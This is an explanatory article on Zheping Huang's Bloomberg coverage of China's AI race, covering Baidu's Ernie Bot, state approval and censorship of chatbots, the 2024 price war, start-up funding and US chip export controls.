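# Zheping Huang's Bloomberg reporting on China's AI race

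## Who Zheping Huang is and what he covers

Zheping Huang is a Chinese journalist who has reported on China's technology companies for Quartz, the South China Morning Post and, from 2019, Bloomberg News. The companies he covered were internet businesses before they developed AI. Baidu runs the country's dominant search engine, Alibaba sells goods online and rents out computing, Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and publishes games, and ByteDance owns TikTok. From 2023, these companies and a number of start-ups raced to build chatbots that could match American ones, while the US government tried to stop them from getting the best chips. Huang covered parts of that race, often with colleagues.

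The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Building the model is called training, and it produces a long list of numbers called parameters, or weights. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. Training has a large upfront cost, while the cost of inference grows with use. Both need processing power, called compute, which in practice requires many specialised AI chips.

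Some developers keep their weights private and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Many Chinese companies have published open-weight models, though they can be as secretive as anyone about their training data, according to the Bloomberg explainer *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and has won over developers from Southeast Asia to the Middle East, Fortune (2026) reported. ByteDance, by contrast, has mostly kept its models private and still has China's most-used AI app, Doubao, which had 100 million daily users over the New Year holiday in February 2026.

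US export controls bar the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, or require a licence for it. Chinese companies may not buy Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, but they can rent time on them in data centres abroad. China Money Network's *China Chip Loophole Puts Howard Lutnick and Cantor Ties under Scrutiny* (2026) describes one example, A201, a site in Malaysia that should open in 2027 and provide computing power to a Chinese tech giant. Some chips also reach Chinese companies directly. DIGITIMES reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors by August 2026. Nobody can work out from the rules alone how much compute a given Chinese company has.

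### From Quartz to Bloomberg

Huang earned a master's degree in journalism at the University of Hong Kong. The fullest account of his early career is *Growing in an international media organisation* (2016), a profile from the university's Journalism and Media Studies Centre. He interned over a winter break at Quartz, a business-news site that Atlantic Media launched in 2012, stayed on part-time through the next semester, and joined as a reporter after graduating. He was the only Chinese national among the Asia team's five reporters.

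Huang thought his first stories were "really horrible". He had no sources and knew no equity analyst he could call for a story about shares, but he had taken all three of the school's electives in business and finance. He also covered subjects outside business, and in 2015 he went to a matchmaking fair in Shanghai to write about single people. His World Economic Forum author page describes him as a reporter covering China for Quartz.

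Huang wrote for the South China Morning Post, Hong Kong's main English-language newspaper, in December 2018 and January 2019. By August 2019 he was at Bloomberg, also in Hong Kong. He was still writing for Bloomberg in February 2025, when he and colleagues published a story on the shopping app Temu. It is unclear whether he still works there at the end of 2026.

The Bloomberg stories that Fortune has republished give a fair idea of Huang's beat. Fortune lists 25 under his name from October 2019 to August 2024. Six are about cryptocurrency (one of them ran twice, under two headlines), six about ByteDance or TikTok, and three about video games. Others cover a memo from Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma and the return of the sitcom *Friends* to Chinese streaming with a lesbian storyline removed. Only one has AI in its headline, a June 2024 story on ByteDance's talks with the American chip company Broadcom.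 The count understates his AI work, because Fortune's editors pick what suits their readers and left out stories such as those on Baidu's chatbot. But the proportions are roughly what one would expect of a reporter who was already covering these companies when they took up AI.

### Before the chatbots

Four of the earlier stories are relevant to the AI reporting. In August 2019 ByteDance, which began with the news app Toutiao, launched a search engine. Baidu had held a near-monopoly on Chinese search since Google left the market in 2010, and Huang (2019) called ByteDance the most serious threat to it yet. The Star published the story in Malaysia on 12 August as *ByteDance brings Google-like search to China* (2019).

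Its most telling part is a set of test searches. Searching for "Hong Kong protests" in Chinese brought up pro-Beijing sources such as the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. A search for "Xi Jinping" returned a biography of China's president and state-media articles about him. Searches on 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, returned commentaries in state-backed publications attacking the 1989 protests.

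Huang's results show that the engine gave one-sided answers on these subjects when somebody tried it, but they are far too little evidence to show how the filtering worked. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) identifies more than 60,000 separate censorship rules across the platforms it examined. It distinguishes "hard" censorship from a "soft" kind, in which a query returns results only from authorised sources. Huang's results look like the soft kind. But he also noted that the engine heavily favoured articles from Toutiao, a news app itself under Chinese censorship, so an outsider could not tell whether the filtering happened in the search engine or at an earlier stage. This problem was harder with the chatbots of 2023, which compose their answers instead of choosing links.

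In *TikTok Owner Forms JV With State Media in Blockchain, AI*, published in December, Huang and Zhou (2019) reported that a ByteDance unit had taken 49% of a new company. Shanghai Dongfang Newspaper, the state-owned operator of the news site The Paper, owned the other 51%. The story has less about AI than its headline suggests. The reporters found the venture in China's official business registry, and neither partner answered their questions.

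A ByteDance spokesperson told Reuters that the partnership was about the digital rights to short videos, as Ding (2019) recounted in Caixin. The venture's registered scope did include AI software and blockchain development, alongside intellectual property services. But the filing is weak evidence of the venture's purpose, though good evidence of who owned it, because a registered scope covers what a company may do, and companies have reason to draw it widely. The registered capital was also only 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, which would not have paid for much AI development.

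In April 2020, Huang (2020) reported a much larger sum in *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud*. Alibaba would spend 200 billion yuan ($28 billion) over three years on data centres and other cloud infrastructure, about half of the whole company's revenue in its 2019 financial year. The money would also support work on chips for AI inference, nearly three years before Chinese companies had chatbots to run on them.

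Cloud revenue had grown 62% in the December quarter, to 10.7 billion yuan. Vey-Sern Ling, an analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, expected the spending to roughly equal the cloud division's revenue over the three years, keeping the division near break-even. At the December rate, three years of revenue would have come to only about 128 billion yuan, so his estimate assumed much more growth. Whether Alibaba kept its promise has to be checked against later accounts. Still, the story has the main elements of later AI spending: a large outlay on compute, a race for scale and no hurry about profit.

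By the time of the fourth story, Beijing had cracked down on the industry. In November 2020 the government stopped the share sale of Ant, Jack Ma's finance company. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following spring and the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion in 2022. It also approved no new video games for eight months. In *China's Tech Truce*, published in the 9 January issue of Bloomberg Businessweek, Huang, Zhang and Zheng (2023) described a truce in which the Communist Party would replace sudden crackdowns with clearer rules, and the companies would accept slower growth and follow Xi's priorities. Game approvals had resumed in April 2022. That December Xi promised to support the big internet platforms, and two days later the party chief of Alibaba's home province visited the company's headquarters.

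The story mentions AI once, in a sentence about where investors were moving their money. The full text, which Communications Today ran in India as *China's Tech giants brace for a new era of slower growth*, cites data from the research company Preqin showing that venture fundraising focused on China fell 81% in the first eleven months of 2022. Investors were leaving consumer internet companies for fields that Xi favoured, including AI and semiconductors. "Put your money where the government is pointing," said Chibo Tang of the venture firm Gobi Partners. Start-up investment was slumping worldwide, so Beijing was not solely to blame for the fall. But capital was already moving toward AI before Baidu unveiled its chatbot, and policy was a large part of the reason.

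"Truce" may be too even-handed a word. Analysts at MERICS, a German research institute on China, concluded that month in *End of tech crackdown + Covid policy + Diplomatic repackaging* that the punishments were ending but the state was still putting continuous control in place. The forecast of slow growth, however, held up well. Bloomberg reported in *Why China Tech Isn't Rebounding After Government Crackdown Ended* (2024) that the big companies were still struggling to get past single-digit growth twenty months later, even as they invested in new technologies. They entered the AI race growing slowly and used to watching Beijing for signals.

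### How to read the stories

A byline names a story's reporters, and Bloomberg's own copies often include more details. *ByteDance Brings Google-Like Search to China* ends with contact details for Huang, a credit to Gao Yuan and Shelly Banjo for assistance, and the names of two editors. Huang is responsible for that story, but nobody outside the newsroom can tell who ran which search.

Shared bylines are even harder to attribute, and the order of names doesn't help. Fortune listed Huang first among the three reporters on the story about Jack Ma's November 2023 memo to Alibaba's staff, while NDTV listed Jane Zhang first. Knowing a colleague's beat helps a little. Bloomberg had hired Zhang to cover start-ups and venture capital (Ahmed, 2022, *Bloomberg hires Zhang as tech reporter*), so a joint story on start-up funding may owe more to her contacts than to his. But that is a guess, and it is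 safer to credit everyone named.

Reprints make it harder to tell which stories are Huang's. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner Forms JV With State Media in Blockchain, AI* (2019), a copy of the joint-venture story, credits "Bloomberg News" instead of Huang and Ina Zhou. The Indian reprint of the truce story names no reporters, and the magazine reseller Magzter lists the story as *China's Tech Truce* by Brustein and VanderMey (2023). The credit to Huang, Zhang and Zheng comes from a library record with issue and page numbers, which is better evidence than a shop page. An unsigned Bloomberg story on Chinese AI might therefore be Huang's, but it shouldn't be attributed to him without a fuller copy.

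Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded and must publish their results, so their revenue figures are about as reliable as business news gets. But management decides how to group those figures. The 10.7 billion yuan in the 2020 story was for cloud computing as a whole, and it was unclear how much of it came from AI. Revenue figures also don't show whether a company's models are any good.

ByteDance is private and publishes no such accounts, so reporters depend more on people and documents inside it. In the truce story, its chief executive, Rubo Liang, tells staff at a December 2022 meeting to spend where it matters and avoid squandering money, according to a transcript that Bloomberg News had viewed. A transcript is better evidence than somebody's memory of a meeting because it preserves the words, but readers have to trust Bloomberg that it is genuine, and they see only the lines the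 reporters chose.

More often the source is "people familiar with the matter", the standard phrase for people the reporter can identify but doesn't name. They might be employees, bankers, investors or officials, and they may well want something from the coverage. If the reporters and editors have checked it properly, such a story can establish that a plan or negotiation existed on a certain date, but not that anything will come of it. In February 2023 Pei Li and Huang reported that Tencent was planning a tournament for the video game Valorant, and added that talks were at an early stage and the date might slip. The same caution applies to the 2024 story on ByteDance and Broadcom, where far more money was at stake. A company's refusal to comment neither confirms nor denies a story.

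Huang's work is news reporting, not advocacy. In these stories he does not argue for or against chip controls or give his own opinion on the risks of AI. The prose carries some judgement, such as the description of ByteDance's results as "dutifully scrubbed" in the search story. But the forecasts and the verdicts on policy come from people he quotes, such as Ling on Alibaba's margins, or Ming Xia, a political scientist in New York, who said in the truce story that Xi's campaign had destroyed the confidence of some entrepreneurs and foreign investors.

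## Baidu's Ernie Bot and the first approved chatbots, 2023 to early 2024

Baidu was the first of China's big internet companies to present a rival to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, introduced Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, using slides and a recorded video of the bot instead of a live demonstration. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% that day and closed 6.4% lower, wiping out about $3 billion in market value, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Investors didn't think much of Baidu's ChatGPT-competitor debut*.

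The fall reflected investors' expectations more than the bot's quality. The shares had jumped almost 15% in February on news that the bot was coming, and nobody could judge from a recording how well it worked. A live demonstration also had risks. A month earlier, Google's parent company had lost $100 billion of market value after its chatbot Bard made a mistake in its first advertisement. Li's assessments were also little help in judging the bot. He told the audience that Ernie Bot was close to ChatGPT or even to GPT-4, the stronger model OpenAI had released that week, but told reporters that matching them was "a high bar".

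That second remark comes from Bloomberg's launch story, which has no reporter's byline. The Edge Singapore's full copy, *Baidu plunges after recorded demo of AI chatbot disappoints*, names only "Bloomberg" as its author. The January scoop that revealed the project has no reporter's byline either. BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese Search Giant Baidu to Launch ChatGPT-Style Bot in March* credits "Bloomberg News" and relies on one unnamed person, who said that Baidu would first build the tool into its search service. The person was right about March, but Baidu launched Ernie Bot as a separate service, and people could only register for access without knowing when they would get it.

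### How the approval system worked

Ernie Bot was open by invitation only for the next five months, while the government wrote its rules for chatbots. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs. No developer of a large language model could have met that standard. Chinese scholars proposed changes in public while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy.

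The final version, the Interim Measures, was softer. The CAC issued it in July with six other regulators (Library of Congress, 2023, *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized*), one of which was the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. Singer and Sheehan interpret the commission's position as second signatory, after the CAC, as a sign that Beijing now cared more about helping its companies catch up.

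The Measures took effect on 15 August. A company whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's security and file its algorithm with the CAC before opening the service to the public. Companies must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain their models when such content gets through. The Measures require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies do the daily work of censorship, and the state can punish them if they do it badly.

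At the end of August, regulators cleared the first group of eleven companies, and six bots were available that week, according to Business Insider's *China's government-approved AI chatbots were released to the public this week* (2023). Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, and the start-ups Baichuan and Zhipu did the same with theirs, DW (2023) reported in *China: Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots*. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, by Singer and Sheehan's count.

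Regulators approved chatbot services but could not read their answers in advance. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Beijing may have come to worry less about this because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

### Huang's test of six chatbots

Huang tried the bots as soon as they opened and published the results in Bloomberg's technology newsletter on 1 September. *Chatting with China's chatbots* (Huang, 2023) covered Baidu's Ernie Bot, ByteDance's Doubao, SenseTime's SenseChat, and the bots of three AI start-ups: Baichuan, Minimax (backed by Tencent) and Zhipu (backed by the food-delivery company Meituan). The newsletter is signed only "Zheping in Hong Kong", but Business Insider's account gives his full name, which confirms that he wrote it.

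He started with politically sensitive questions, and the bots avoided them in different ways. Ernie usually tried to change the subject by saying, "Let's talk about something else." Zhipu would start typing and then stop, or give a controversial answer and delete it moments later. Minimax blocked questions it deemed "illegal". When he asked whether Taiwan is a country, all six gave Beijing's official position that the self-governing island is an inseparable part of China. Ernie added that a Chinese military takeover was possible.

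SenseChat gave the most surprising answer when Huang asked whether anyone had ever criticised Xi Jinping. It said yes, and listed his personal life, his public policies, dictatorship and censorship as the main targets. Yet its answer about the economy was the most deferential of the six. It said that the international consensus was "very stable", while most of the others mentioned an ageing population, geopolitical tensions and rising unemployment, and Zhipu called the situation "a mix of joys and sorrows".

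Huang also tested general ability. He asked why Ludwig van Beethoven wasn't releasing new music, and most of the bots failed to point out that he had been dead for almost 200 years. Doubao, SenseChat and Zhipu could chat comfortably in English. For common tasks, Huang graded Zhipu "very good", Doubao, Ernie and SenseChat "good", and Baichuan and Minimax "fair". He found all six weaker than GPT-4, his benchmark.

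Huang's test showed that the approval process didn't catch everything, because SenseChat listed criticisms of Xi after its maker had received approval. The test is much weaker evidence of how often the chatbots gave such answers. A chatbot can answer the same question differently the next time, and Huang did not publish a full list of his questions or say how many times he asked each one. His grades are one user's impressions after about a day. He also said that he had not tried harder tasks, such as coding a website or summarising a dissertation, where the gap to GPT-4 might have looked quite different.

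Other reporters' tests support his findings about Ernie. The news agency AFP tried it the same week and got state-approved answers to taboo questions and some refusals (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). The BBC (2023), in *Elusive Ernie*, frequently got the same suggestion to talk about something else. Examples in Language Log's *Chatbot censorship in China* (2023) show how broad the restrictions were. Ernie said, for instance, that it didn't yet know how to answer "Is Tibet a good place?" None of these tests measured how often this happened, and they included almost nothing on the other five bots.

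### What larger tests found

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) measured how often models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics. They put 145 questions to four Chinese and five American models in 100 separate conversations each, which produced 14,500 answers per model in each language tested. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media.

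When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions and Ernie Bot refused 32%. DeepSeek, a newer Chinese model tested in 2025, refused about 36%. ChatGLM, the model family behind Zhipu's bot, refused only 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter, and some were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

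Huang had also ranked Zhipu first and put Baichuan in the bottom group, but the match is less impressive than it looks because he graded the chatbots on common tasks, not openness. Pan and Xu used the interface for software developers, so they could have missed a filter in Zhipu's app like the one that deleted answers in front of Huang. The version of ChatGLM they tested also predates the Measures. Their rates apply to questions chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, and a person asking for recipes would see far fewer refusals. They drew up the questions in June 2023, so the list contains nothing that became sensitive later.

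It is harder to show that the government's rules caused the refusals, because the models might simply have learned from censored Chinese text. Pan and Xu tested this by asking the same questions in English. The models refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which would be odd if the Chinese models were just worse at answering. Deliberate restriction is therefore the most likely main cause, though Pan and Xu say they have not proved it.

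Censored text seems to have some effect of its own, including outside China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of this effect in every model tested. Fortune (2026) described research in *Nature* on Chinese media in a widely used open training dataset, and concluded that the effects may reach models built elsewhere.

Filtering would explain the deleted answers that Huang saw. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic between five Chinese services and a user's browser in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran each of the 240 resulting queries five times. Some filters stopped a question before the model began to answer, while others checked the answer as it was being sent and removed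 it from the screen. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen who leads China, an answer naming Xi reached the browser, but the user saw only a content warning.

Baidu-Chat, a separate service from the Ernie Bot that Huang tried, blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once. Doubao blocked 14. But Ablove and colleagues counted only blocking by filters outside the model, and a filter has nothing to block if the model has learned to give the official line, as all six bots did when Huang asked about Taiwan. Refusal rates can also be low when censorship is very thorough. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that DeepSeek refused more often than Ernie, while Ernie more readily gave long, misleading answers. Ernie called reports of internment camps for Uyghurs "rumours" from hostile forces.

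Ablove and colleagues also found that filters on questions were highly consistent, but filters on answers were not. Of 349 queries whose answers were filtered at least once, only 29 had them filtered in all five runs. A reporter who asks a question once, as Huang may have done, could easily see an answer that the next user would not.

### Baidu's claims and its accounts

On 17 October 2023 Li said that a new model, Ernie 4.0, was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4", a much bolder claim than he had made in March. This time he demonstrated the model live, with questions about buying property, maths problems and a request for a martial-arts novel. The Bloomberg story, which ran in Fortune as *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023), again names no reporter.

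Less than seven weeks earlier, Huang had found that Ernie lagged behind GPT-4, but he had tested an earlier version, so his result doesn't refute Li's claim. But Li offered little support for it. A company can prepare for its own demonstration, and a handful of good answers cannot show equality "in any respect". In June Baidu had claimed that an earlier Ernie beat GPT-4 at several Chinese-language tasks, citing a test by a state newspaper. An independent test of both models on the same unseen questions would have been far more convincing.

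In his February 2024 report on Baidu's earnings, Huang wrote that Ernie Bot had passed 100 million users, up from the 45 million Baidu had given in October. Baidu's revenue had risen 6% in the last quarter of 2023, while its net income had fallen 48%. In May he reported that revenue had risen just 1% in the first quarter of 2024.

The user count does not support Li's claim about Ernie 4.0. TechNode (2024) credited the 100 million users to Baidu's early start and the bot's inclusion in China's largest search engine. Ernie 4.0 was also the paid version, while the free one ran on the older Ernie 3.5, so most users had probably never tried the model that Li compared with GPT-4. User counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to the technology. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Chinese companies gave away so much through their AI apps at the Lunar New Year in 2026 that the orders caused chaos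 in some takeaway shops, and daily use rose to a record.

Revenue is no better a test of the model, because very little of it came from AI. Baidu earned 656 million yuan from generative AI and related services that quarter, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu reports modest revenue growth*. That was about 2% of its 35 billion yuan in revenue, more than half of which came from online advertising. Li expected the AI figure to reach several billion yuan in 2024. But even 4 billion would be only about 3% of a year's revenue at that rate, so Ernie could have improved greatly without much effect on the total.

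The fall in profit must have come mostly from items that Baidu's adjusted net profit excludes, a category that includes employees' stock compensation. Bamboo Works' *Baidu sees big potential in Ernie Bot as profit drops* reports that adjusted net profit rose 44% to 7.76 billion yuan. The South China Morning Post attributed the fall partly to heavy spending on AI, but if the cost of running and improving Ernie had caused it, adjusted profit should have fallen too.

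The accounts better show whether Ernie had become a business, and it was a small but fast-growing one. About 26,000 companies used it through Baidu's developer interface in December, up 150% from the previous quarter. Li also said Ernie 3.5's inference costs had fallen 99% since March 2023, which made it much cheaper to serve free users.

### Ernie Bot becomes free

Baidu and its rivals cut the prices of their models in 2024. On 13 February 2025 Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would be free for everyone from 1 April, as would a new search function that could plan and use other tools. Lim (2025) reported in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product, free* that Baidu cited lower inference costs. That is plausible, but competition from ByteDance and DeepSeek is at least as good an explanation. By Baidu's count Ernie Bot had 430 million users in November 2024, more than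 four times as many as in February, but the company still found it hard to charge for its best version.

In March 2025 Baidu released Ernie X1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Baidu had become the challenger, as the headline of Fortune's *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek* (2025) shows. It later introduced Ernie 5.0 and its own new AI chips. According to eWeek's *Baidu Unveils ERNIE 5.0, New AI Chips*, the model was meant to compete with OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, the last three of which had no public chatbot when Li played his video in March 2023.

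## Price cuts, start-up money and the search for chips, 2024

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released an open-weight model called V2. It was so cheap that China's biggest internet companies cut their prices within about two weeks. The customers were mainly businesses, which build a model into their own software and pay by the token, a small piece of text. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) explains that 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words for ChatGPT.

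DeepSeek charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens for V2 and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million tokens for Ernie 4.0, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Zhipu soon cut the price of an entry-level model, and ByteDance priced its main Doubao model slightly below V2. On 21 May Alibaba cut the prices of nine Qwen models, and four hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free.

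The table gives prices per million input tokens. The last column shows the cost of having each model read 1,000 novels of 75,000 words, or about 100 million tokens in total.

| Model | Date | Before | After | Cost of reading 1,000 novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2 | 6 May | new model | 1 yuan | 100 yuan |
| Zhipu GLM-3-Turbo | 11 May | 5 yuan | 1 yuan | 500 yuan, then 100 |
| ByteDance Doubao, main model | 15 May | new price | 0.8 yuan | 80 yuan |
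| Alibaba Qwen-Long | 21 May | 20 yuan | 0.5 yuan | 2,000 yuan, then 50 |
| Baidu Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | 21 May | paid | free | nothing |

Most of these figures come from KrASIA. *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) gives much the same sequence but dates Zhipu's cut to 13 May. Qwen-Long's price for the job fell from about $275 to $7 overnight. Summaries of the novels would have cost extra, because companies usually charge separately for output.

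Some advertised discounts were less impressive than they sounded. ByteDance said its price was 99.3% below the industry average, which implies an average of about 114 yuan per million tokens. That is close to the price of Ernie 4.0, Baidu's best model, and far above what Alibaba or Zhipu charged for the models in the table. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI did not join the price cuts and kept its price at 20 yuan.

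Huang does not appear to have written about the price war. The copy of Bloomberg's main story in EMEA Tribune (2024) names no lead reporter and credits only Gao Yuan, for assistance.

### What could explain the cuts

There is good technical reason to think DeepSeek could charge less because its V2 model was cheaper to run. Language models generate text using a mechanism called attention, which requires the chip to store data about every earlier token. This data takes up memory and limits how many users one chip can serve at once. V2 compressed the data so that it needed only 5–13% of the memory of the usual design, according to Yu, who interviewed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in July 2024. If that memory were the only limit, a chip could serve roughly 8 to 20 times as many users. V2 also saved computation by using only some of its 236 billion parameters for each token.

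Liang told Yu that DeepSeek did not subsidise its prices and made a small profit. He also said that the big companies had much higher costs and were following him at a loss. He could only estimate his rivals' costs, and he had an interest in making DeepSeek look more efficient than them.

Zhang Yi, an analyst at Canalys, told Chen and Zheng that subsidies can make sense for Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance because they also rent out computing, and a business that comes for a cheap model may stay for storage and servers. Alibaba had a particular reason to try this, because its cloud division was losing market share and had already cut the prices of more than 100 services by up to 55% in March.

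The companies also had little revenue to lose. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Ernie Bot's paid version had brought in less than $500,000 from subscriptions and in-app purchases in over a year, Zhang (2024) reported in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*. Doubao, which was free, had already overtaken Ernie in monthly users on iPhones.

Outsiders cannot tell from prices alone which of these explanations is right. KrASIA estimated that a High-Flyer server could earn up to $35.40 an hour at full use, with a gross margin above 70%, which implies a running cost of at most about $10.60 an hour. If the cost stayed at $10.60 however busy the server was, DeepSeek would lose money at the same price when customers used less than 30% of its capacity. Outsiders would need to know what the hardware cost and how busy it was, and the companies published neither.

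Baidu's costs cannot have changed much in the four hours after Alibaba's announcement, so competition must explain why it acted that day. Baidu must have been paying for its free models from other income, since a price of zero cannot cover the cost of running even an efficient model. Alibaba's case is harder to judge, because Baidu had claimed a 99% fall in its own inference costs over the previous year, and a similar fall at Alibaba could have paid for the whole Qwen-Long cut.

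Prices for the best models did not keep falling. In May 2026 DeepSeek settled on 3 yuan per million input tokens and 6 yuan per million output tokens for V4-Pro, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. That was three times V2's price, though V4-Pro was a far stronger model.

### Why Alibaba gives Qwen away

Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) and sells access to others. The May 2024 price cuts covered both kinds, according to Le's *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

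Alibaba can make money from Qwen without charging for downloads, because developers need chips to run it and Alibaba rents those out. Companies that have adapted Qwen to their own work also have a reason to use the next version. Liang told Yu that openness also helps a company recruit, because talented engineers like to see other people build on their work. This probably applies to Alibaba too.

Alibaba cannot charge much more for its open-weight models than it costs to run them, because another cloud company can run the same models and sell access for less. It has to make its money from computing and from the models it keeps private. ByteDance had less need to attract developers with open weights because it had a hugely popular app of its own.

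Luz Ding, not Huang, wrote Bloomberg's later story on the model family's third generation. *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race* (Ding, 2025) described the pace of Chinese releases as "breakneck".

### Moonshot's funding

The price war was harder on start-ups, which had no cloud business to support them. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, depended mostly on investors. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that it was also trying to earn money from tips, which users could pay to get priority when the service was busy.

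On 5 August 2024 Huang reported that Moonshot had raised more than $300 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion. Tencent and Gaorong Capital joined the round, along with Alibaba, which already owned a stake. Bloomberg Law's copy, *Tencent Joins $300 Million Financing for China’s AI Unicorn* (2024), shows no byline, so he may share the credit with colleagues. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Moonshot declined to comment.

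The figures fit an earlier report by Osawa and Liu of The Information, whom Bloomberg credited. They had written that Moonshot was seeking money at a valuation of $3 billion before the investment, and adding $300 million gives $3.3 billion. A few months earlier, it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 billion before the investment, or $2.5 billion after it. The valuation before investment roughly doubled between the two rounds, but investors' estimate of the existing company rose only about 20%, from $2.5 billion after the first round to $3 billion before the second.

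Alibaba was funding a competitor to Qwen as a hedge. A start-up that trains large models is also a good customer for a cloud company, whichever chatbot wins.

Moonshot's valuation has since risen about fifteenfold. In June 2026 the company was about to close a funding round at a valuation of $20 billion and was already discussing another at $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026). By October it was valued at $50 billion and planned to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

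These valuations mostly reflect hopes for the future. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's financial adviser put the company's annual recurring revenue at more than $200 million, so investors in the round that valued it at $20 billion were paying up to 100 times revenue. Still, the price war did not stop Moonshot from raising money.

### ByteDance's talks with Broadcom

Liang told Yu that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." ByteDance was even richer and had the same problem. It had stockpiled Nvidia chips, including versions made for China, according to The Edge Malaysia.

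In June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance was working with Broadcom, an American chip designer, on an AI processor. A matching text in Fast Company Middle East cites two unnamed sources, who said that the chip would comply with US export rules and that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) would make it. The design was for a 5-nanometre manufacturing process. Smaller numbers refer to newer generations of the technology.

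Bloomberg followed with Huang's *TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom* (2024), which credited Reuters for the compliance claim and the information about TSMC's role. Huang's own source, one person familiar with the discussions, was more cautious, saying the companies had not reached a deal. The person added that Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centres. This was probably the most useful new fact in the story, because it meant the talks concerned a successor to an existing product. None of the three companies responded to requests for comment.

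### The rules the chip had to meet

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and some equipment for making chips. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it could move data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The government would normally refuse the licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

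The processing score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers being processed. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold. On 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, but the bit length doubles, so the score stays the same.

Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the same processing score as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. That was too slow to meet the first test for restriction, so Nvidia could legally sell the chip.

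In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-transfer test. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence. The bureau also added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily set out the new limits:

- The main tier covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more.
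- A second tier covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the US export limits. It does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, just below the limit of 3.2. By this formula, it has about 15% of the H100's processing power. But the formula ignores how fast a chip can read its own memory, which matters a great deal for inference, and the H20 reads its memory very fast.

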